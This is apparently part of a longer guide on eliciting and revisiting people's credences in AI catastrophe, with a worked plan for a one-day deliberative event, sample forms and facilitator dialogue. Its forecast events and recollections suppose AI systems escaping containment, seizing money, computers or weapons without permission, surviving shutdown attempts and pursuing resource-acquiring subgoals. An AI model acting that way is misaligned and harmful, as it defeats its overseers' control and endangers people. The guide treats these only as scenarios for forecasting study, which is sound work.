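People sometimes disagree about how to describe the evidence once it arrives. When GPT-5.2 reached the programming score that LEAP's median expert had expected for 2030, the institute took it as a sign that experts were underestimating AI. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one of the test's 15 problems and had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2's five added only two. Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts hadn't said whether they cared about the best single model or about what all models combined could do.

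Broad cruxes are even easier to dispute. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan says that his view of AI as a "normal technology" is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself. He deserves credit for naming what would prove him wrong. But if one company's research speed doubled, his critics could call that a discontinuity and he could disagree, without either side misreading him.

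People may also reinterpret a crux after it has been met. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have said it was time to panic once AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both have now happened, and has changed his mind. He scorns people who say that of course AI can do these things, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will worry when it does the next thing.

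In his 2025 essay, Patel defended some shifting of goalposts. Had he seen the AI model Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old test for general intelligence had been too narrow. Patel gives another example in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of a popular mathematics channel. In 2023 he had asked Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be a general intelligence. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

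It is fair for participants to change what evidence they ask for if an earlier sign didn't lead to what they predicted. Patel expected a model that good to automate jobs, and could check that it hadn't. Someone who dismisses a sign without pointing to a failed prediction has only changed the test. Participants should therefore write down, next to each crux, what they expect to follow from it.

Hindsight is a subtler problem, because people tend to remember their old views as closer to their new ones than they were. Aaronson's "wake me up" test is a recollection of what people used to say, so nobody can check its exact terms. Patel's account may also have drifted a little. He remembers saying "the better part of a decade" earlier in 2026, but in a December 2025 essay he wrote that he expected true general intelligence "in the next decade or two". He may instead have shortened his estimate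 in between, and the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. We know about the difference only because the dated essay recorded his earlier view.

Even dramatic evidence can't move people much if they already expected it. If someone puts extinction at 10% and gives an event a 90% chance, the event can raise their credence in extinction to at most 10% / 0.9, or about 11%. In 2023 the concerned group thought it 65% likely that researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing subgoals such as acquiring resources. The theory behind the group's worries predicts this behavior, but the examples wouldn't have changed the median member's credence at all. One member explained, "I think that this is not very difficult to demonstrate". If such examples appear and the group is no more alarmed, the first explanation to consider is that its members already thought them likely.

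### A written record with a review date

Most of these failures are easier to catch if each participant writes down the crux, signs it and agrees to revisit it on a set day. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also lists reasons it might come earlier, such as AI speeding up its own development, or later, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028. Readers can hold him to his forecasts, but he doesn't say how far his dates would move if one of those things happened, so nobody will be able to tell whether he updated enough.

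Here is a fuller record for Kavita, who starts at 10%.

| Part of the record | Kavita's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2030, an AI system takes control of money, computers or weapons without its developer's permission, at a cost of over $5 million |
| Chance of the event | 20% |
| Credence in extinction if it happens | 30%, or 40% if it happens before 2028 |
| Credence if it doesn't | 5% |
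| Near miss | If a system tries and its developer stops it in time, 12% |
| What she expects to follow | Further incidents within two years, each more costly |
| What she is ruling out | That AI could become dangerous without any early incidents |
| Who decides | Three judges named in advance |
| Review dates | Every January until 2031 |

The near miss and the earlier date are included because real events seldom happen the way people imagined. They also make her main figures more precise. The 30% is for an event in 2028 or later, and the 5% is an average over every future without the event, including the near misses.

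On the review day, the judges first rule on whether the event happened, without seeing how anyone said they would update. Participants then state their current credence and try to remember their old one. They see the record of their earlier answers only after that, because otherwise some would copy the credence they had predicted to look consistent. The gap between the remembered and the recorded credence shows how far hindsight has affected them. Finally, each person explains any difference between the update they predicted and the one they made.

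Suppose it is January 2031, the event hasn't happened, there was no near miss, and Kavita says 9%. She had promised to go from 10% to 5%, so in log odds she has moved about a sixth of the way. She may have ignored good news, or alarming evidence from the same four years may have offset it. The organisers can compare her with participants who also started near 10% but named unrelated cruxes. If those participants are still at 10%, Kavita has probably updated too little. If they have risen to 16%, the general news was bad, and once the organisers allow for that, her fall is nearly as large as she predicted.

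One person's result could easily be noise, but 40 records would be enough for a first look at whether people generally change their credences less or more than they say they will. The organisers need addresses that will still work in four years and a named person responsible for sending the January email.

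## A complete plan for a one-day public event

A convener can fit the main steps into one Saturday with 60 people. This plan is for an event in spring 2027 and uses four of the model claims: a government blocking or withdrawing an AI system, an AI takeover of money, computers or weapons that costs over $5 million, AI systems that nobody can overrule, and human extinction. Each step is labeled "AI risk" if somebody has tried it on AI risk, "borrowed" if it comes from work on other subjects, or "inferred" if it seems to follow from other findings but nobody appears to have tested it.

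### Before the day

*Participatory Methods Toolkit* (Elliott, 2005) advises at least 250 to 300 participants for a deliberative poll. With 60 participants, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, even if the sample were random. The event can therefore show how the participants' credences change and what evidence they ask for, but not what the country thinks.

The organisers first survey a random sample of people, asking for their credence in each claim and then whether they would like to attend (borrowed). At the response rates of Meta's 2023 forum in the US, they need about 750 survey answers to get 250 volunteers. They choose 150 of the volunteers by lot and invite them, and about 60 will come. The other 100 serve as a control group, and about 60 of them will complete the later form.

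A day in a conference hall may put off more people than Meta's online forum did. Involve's *How to guides* suggest a gift of about £75 a day, and DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends help with childcare and eldercare. Organisers should also send the later forms to people who accepted but didn't come, or they will be comparing the keenest invitees with an ordinary control group.

The recruitment survey is the best place to compare answer formats, since 750 people give a much clearer result than 60 (inferred). Half the respondents can state their credence in the extinction claim as a percentage and the other half as "1 in X". On the day, everyone uses percentages.

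Members of the control group fill in the first and second forms at home on the day of the event, and another form six months later. They can then have an event of their own. Holding it sooner, such as a month after the first event, would leave no control group to compare with at six months. The use of a control group is also borrowed from other work, as no event that asked for credences in AI risk appears to have had one.

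Elliott wants participants to have briefing papers at least a week ahead. But *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends holding background information back until after the first estimates, because experts can anchor even on irrelevant numbers in it. Organisers can satisfy both by splitting the papers (inferred). They send a booklet a week ahead that explains the claims and the arguments on each side but gives nobody's probability. They hand out a separate page of forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public only after participants have completed the first form.

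Two experts who disagree should review the booklet, for example one with a credence in extinction above 10% and one below 1%. Each approves the account of their own side, and both sign the whole booklet, a practice borrowed from Elliott's advisory groups. If they can't agree on a fact, the booklet includes both versions.

The six facilitators need half a day of training, including practice at spotting credences that contradict each other. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* has templates for timelines and facilitation plans.

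### The day in minutes

| Start | Minutes | Step | Why it comes here | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | 15 | Welcome and ground rules | People relax once they know that they don't have to agree | Borrowed |
| 9.45 | 20 | First form, alone and in silence | Nobody has heard another participant's number | AI risk |
| 10.05 | 15 | Answers shown as unnamed dots; page of outside forecasts | These numbers can no longer affect the first form | Borrowed |
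| 10.20 | 50 | Six groups of ten compare reasons and write two questions each | They can see that they disagree and want to know why | Borrowed |
| 11.10 | 15 | Break | Organisers remove duplicate questions | |
| 11.25 | 50 | Experts answer the questions | Participants have found out what they don't know | Borrowed |
| 12.15 | 45 | Lunch | | |
| 13.00 | 30 | Evidence sheet, alone, with an arithmetic check | Participants have heard enough to think of useful events | AI risk, but only with experts and forecasters |
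| 13.30 | 20 | Pairs answer each other's events | Both people have already written their own | Inferred |
| 13.50 | 20 | Each group puts its three best events on cards | The pairs have found the unclear wording | Inferred |
| 14.10 | 15 | Break | Organisers merge similar cards, leaving about 12 | |
| 14.25 | 15 | Everyone sorts the cards, using phones | The ranking decides what the groups discuss next | Inferred |
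| 14.40 | 40 | Groups discuss the top four cards | Ten minutes each is enough to find the main dispute | Inferred |
| 15.20 | 30 | Experts answer questions about those cards | Participants now know which answers could move them | Borrowed |
| 15.50 | 15 | Second form, alone | Participants haven't yet seen how the group has moved | AI risk |
| 16.05 | 15 | Results and dates of the follow-up | Nothing said now can affect the second form | Borrowed |

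Participants fill in the second form before the closing session because Elliott found it best to survey people before the final plenary, where social pressure is strongest. The timing of the evidence sheet is harder to defend. If participants filled it in before lunch, the experts couldn't influence which events they name. But many people struggle to name evidence against their own view, and hearing other people's reasons all morning should give them some ideas.

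Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. In this plan, participants give four credences in the morning, seven numbers on the evidence sheet and four credences at the end. That makes 15 answers, which leaves little room for extra claims.

Four experts, two from each side, answer questions but make no speeches. In the *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, which a US health agency used, at least two experts answer each question and take about two minutes each. At that pace, 50 minutes allows about ten questions, so every group gets one answered and four groups get a second. One expert from each side should answer each question, and the sides should take turns going first.

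The guide forbids a show of hands on opinions because it would reveal views that participants gave privately on the forms. It also tells facilitators never to say that a participant's statement is false. They can ask what others think, point to a page of the briefing or suggest the point as a question for the experts. They shouldn't give more time to people who say they know a lot about AI. Hemming reports in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* that people's ratings of their own expertise on natural-resource questions did not correlate significantly with their accuracy, but that estimates improved after discussion.

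### The form, filled in by two people

The first column shows the form as participants see it. The first five rows are the morning form for the extinction claim. The rest are the evidence sheet, where participants first write their credence again in case it has changed. Selma and Theo are invented, and neither changed their credence over the morning. Participants give the low and high figures before their credence because Hemming and colleagues found that people otherwise stay too close to their best guess.

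| Form | Selma | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim:** before 2100, the human population will fall below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause | | |
| Suppose you studied this for a year. Give a low figure… | 3% | 0.01% |
| …and a high one, so that you are 90% sure your credence would end up between them | 40% | 3% |
| Your credence today | 15% | 0.5% |
| Your main reason | "Companies are racing and nobody can make them stop" | "Somebody can always pull the plug" |
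| An event by 31 December 2027 that would **raise** your credence | An AI system takes control of money, computers or weapons without permission, at a cost of over $5 million | An AI system is still running a week after its developer tried to shut it down |
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 2% |
| Your credence if it does | 25% | 10% |
| Your credence if it doesn't | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| An event by 31 December 2027 that would **lower** your credence | The US and China agree to let inspectors check how companies train the largest AI systems | A laboratory independent of the companies tests all the leading systems and can shut down every one |
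| Chance that it happens | 10% | 60% |
| Your credence if it does | 8% | 0.3% |
| Your credence if it doesn't | 16% | 0.8% |

The deadline is the end of 2027 so that the twelve-month follow-up can check every event. This deadline rules out some good evidence that will take longer to arrive, but participants can add a later event on the back.

### What the facilitator says

Before anyone starts on the evidence sheet, the facilitator works through an example on an unrelated topic, such as whether rain will stop a wedding. McCaslin and colleagues avoid examples close to the subject because participants may copy them. They also suggest telling anyone who hesitates that a rough number is fine and only serves as a baseline.

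Selma first wrote "if AI gets out of control" as the event that would raise her credence. The facilitator asks, "What would the newspaper say that morning?" Selma describes an AI system emptying bank accounts, and the facilitator shows her the card for the $5 million incident, which she adopts as her event. She has not written an event that would lower her credence. The facilitator asks, "If the risk turned out to be much smaller than you think, what might you see by the end of this year?" She says somebody would have to make the companies stop racing, and after a minute she thinks of the inspectors.

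Theo's numbers are inconsistent. He first gave the failed shutdown a 10% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the shutdown failed. The facilitator says, "Picture 1,000 ways the future could go. You expect a failed shutdown in 100 of them, and extinction in 10 of those 100. But you put extinction at 0.5%, which is only 5 of the 1,000. Which of your numbers looks wrong to you?"

Theo decides that he set the chance of the shutdown too high and lowers it to 2%. "Then it happens in 20 futures," the facilitator says, "and 2 of those end in extinction. That leaves 3 extinctions among the other 980, or about 0.3%. Does 0.3% sound right for the futures where it doesn't happen?" He agrees. The facilitator hasn't broken the rule against correcting people, because Theo's own numbers conflicted and Theo chose which one to change.

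The facilitator also asks Theo, "What if no laboratory runs the test?" He adds that in that case the event doesn't count either way, and that his 60% assumes somebody runs it.

### Comparing the two sheets

At 13.30, Selma and Theo swap their raising events, and each answers the three questions about the other's event. Selma gives the failed shutdown a 15% chance. Theo gives the $5 million incident a 5% chance, and says his credence would rise to 1% if it happened and otherwise stay about the same. The facilitator puts their credences side by side.

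| | Selma | Theo | Selma's odds as a multiple of Theo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15% | 0.5% | 35 |
| $5 million incident happens | 25% | 1% | 33 |
| It doesn't happen | 12.5% | 0.5% | 28 |
| Failed shutdown happens | 35% | 10% | 5 |
| It doesn't happen | 11.5% | 0.3% | 43 |

A failed shutdown would alarm them both, Theo far more than he is used to. It would leave them about as far apart as they are now, with odds that differ by a factor of 5, although the gap in percentage points would grow from 14.5 to 25. It probably won't happen, in which case each will become a little less worried. A failed shutdown is still the better subject for their remaining ten minutes, because each would treat it as serious evidence.

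"Do you mean the same thing by it?" the facilitator asks. Selma would count a stolen copy that somebody runs on their own computer, but Theo wouldn't, because a person is keeping it running. They add "without human help" to the event's description and reconsider their estimates. Selma lowers hers from 15% to 8%, so some of the difference between their estimates came from the wording.

Sixty sheets make 1,770 pairs, too many to compare by hand during the day. The organisers can compare them in a spreadsheet afterwards and tell each participant which event would most narrow their differences with the rest of the group.

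### Six and twelve months later

Elliott suggests an optional second follow-up six months to a year after a deliberative poll. This plan borrows the idea, which has never been tried for credences in AI risk, and needs follow-ups at both six months and a year. In autumn 2027, participants and the control group fill in the second form again to show how much of the change has lasted. In spring 2028, after the judges have ruled on every event, participants state their credences again and compare them with their old sheets.

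If neither of Selma's events has happened, the quiet year should lower her credence to 12.5%, and the lack of an agreement should raise it slightly, to about 13%. This 2-point change is too small to distinguish from random drift in one person's credence. The organisers should therefore test whether, across all participants, credences have risen more among those who predicted a rise than among those who predicted a fall.

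Dropout can be low even after a long gap. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, 463 of the 526 people who deliberated in Dallas answered a later follow-up. At the same rate, 53 of the 60 participants here would answer.

### The public report

The organisers can write most of the report before the event and leave blanks for the results. A fixed template makes it harder to drop a result that disappoints them.

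| Part | Text to complete |
|---|---|
| Who took part | "We surveyed __ people and invited __, of whom __ came. __ participants and __ members of the control group completed both forms. __ paid for the event, and __ and __ reviewed the briefing." |
| Before and after | "The median credence in [exact wording of the claim] went from __% to __% among participants and from __% to __% in the control group. __ participants raised their credence, __ lowered it and __ kept it." Below, two rows of dots show every answer on each form. |
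| Reasons | "People who raised their credence most often said __. People who lowered it said __. People who kept it said __." |
| Evidence | The ranked list, with a deadline for each event |
| Minority views | "__ participants disagreed with most of the group about __. They explain it like this: __." The people concerned approve the text. |
| Not measured | "We don't know whether these credences are accurate, what the whole country would say, or whether other experts would have moved people differently. We won't know until spring 2028 whether participants update as they expect." |
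| Next dates | "Participants will answer again on __ and __. __, __ and __ will judge whether the events have happened." |

If answers drift by about 10 points at random and 60 people in each group complete both forms, the two groups' average changes could differ by almost 4 points through chance alone. The report should state that margin next to the result.

The ranked list might start like this (the figures are invented).

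| Rank | Event | Deadline | Median chance | Participants it matters to | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system is still running, without human help, a week after its developer tried to shut it down | 31 December 2027 | 6% | 31 | Up |
| 2 | An independent laboratory can shut down every leading system | 31 December 2027 | 45% | 24 | Down |
| 3 | An AI system takes control of money, computers or weapons, at a cost of over $5 million | 31 December 2027 | 12% | 19 | Up |
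| Minority | The US and China agree on inspections | 31 December 2027 | 5% | 6, all strongly | Down |

"Matters to" is the number of people who scored the card 10 or higher in the sorting exercise. The summary should put this list next to the median credence in extinction, because a reader who thinks the median is absurd can still watch for the first event on the list.

### A 90-minute version

The closest precedent for a short version is the hour-long Harvard event that Kestin and Soares led. The version below gives each side a speaker and adds one question about evidence.

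| Minute | Step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The host reads out one claim and explains the form | Borrowed |
| 5–12 | First form, on phones: credence, main reason and one event that would change the credence, with its chance | AI risk, except the event |
| 12–15 | The host shows the answers as dots | Borrowed |
| 15–39 | Two speakers, 12 minutes each, in an order decided by a coin toss | Borrowed |
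| 39–54 | Each speaker restates the other's case, gives a credence and names an event that would change it | AI risk, in a longer form |
| 54–64 | Neighbours in the audience compare their events | Inferred |
| 64–79 | Speakers answer questions about evidence | Borrowed |
| 79–87 | Second form, in silence | AI risk |
| 87–90 | Results, and a link for the follow-up | Borrowed |

A convener with two hours should spend the extra time on the conversations between neighbours. The *Community Conversation Guide* (2020), which Canadian organisers used to collect public views on pandemic planning, has each group appoint a host and a note taker from its own members, so the groups don't need trained facilitators.

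The short version drops the random sample, the control group, the reviewed booklet, the facilitators and the card sorting. Without a random sample, the results describe only people who come to talks about AI. Without facilitators, many of the events that participants say would change their credences will be too vague to judge, and few participants will notice when their own numbers conflict. Software can catch some conflicts if the form also asks what credence participants would hold if the event they named happened.

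The most serious loss is the control group, which the organisers can partly replace (inferred). They send the first form to ticket holders a week before the event and ask the same people again at the start. If the average moves by 3 points before anyone has spoken, a rise of 3 points by the end is weak evidence that the event changed people's views. This comparison doesn't show whether people answered to please the speakers, so the organisers should send everyone the form again a month later.

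At Harvard, 24 people answered only the second form, and more answered only the first. Putting a numbered card on every seat and allowing eight minutes of silence before the results should produce more complete pairs of forms. The two speakers should fill in the full evidence sheet beforehand for the organisers to publish, since they, unlike the audience, can spend an hour on it.
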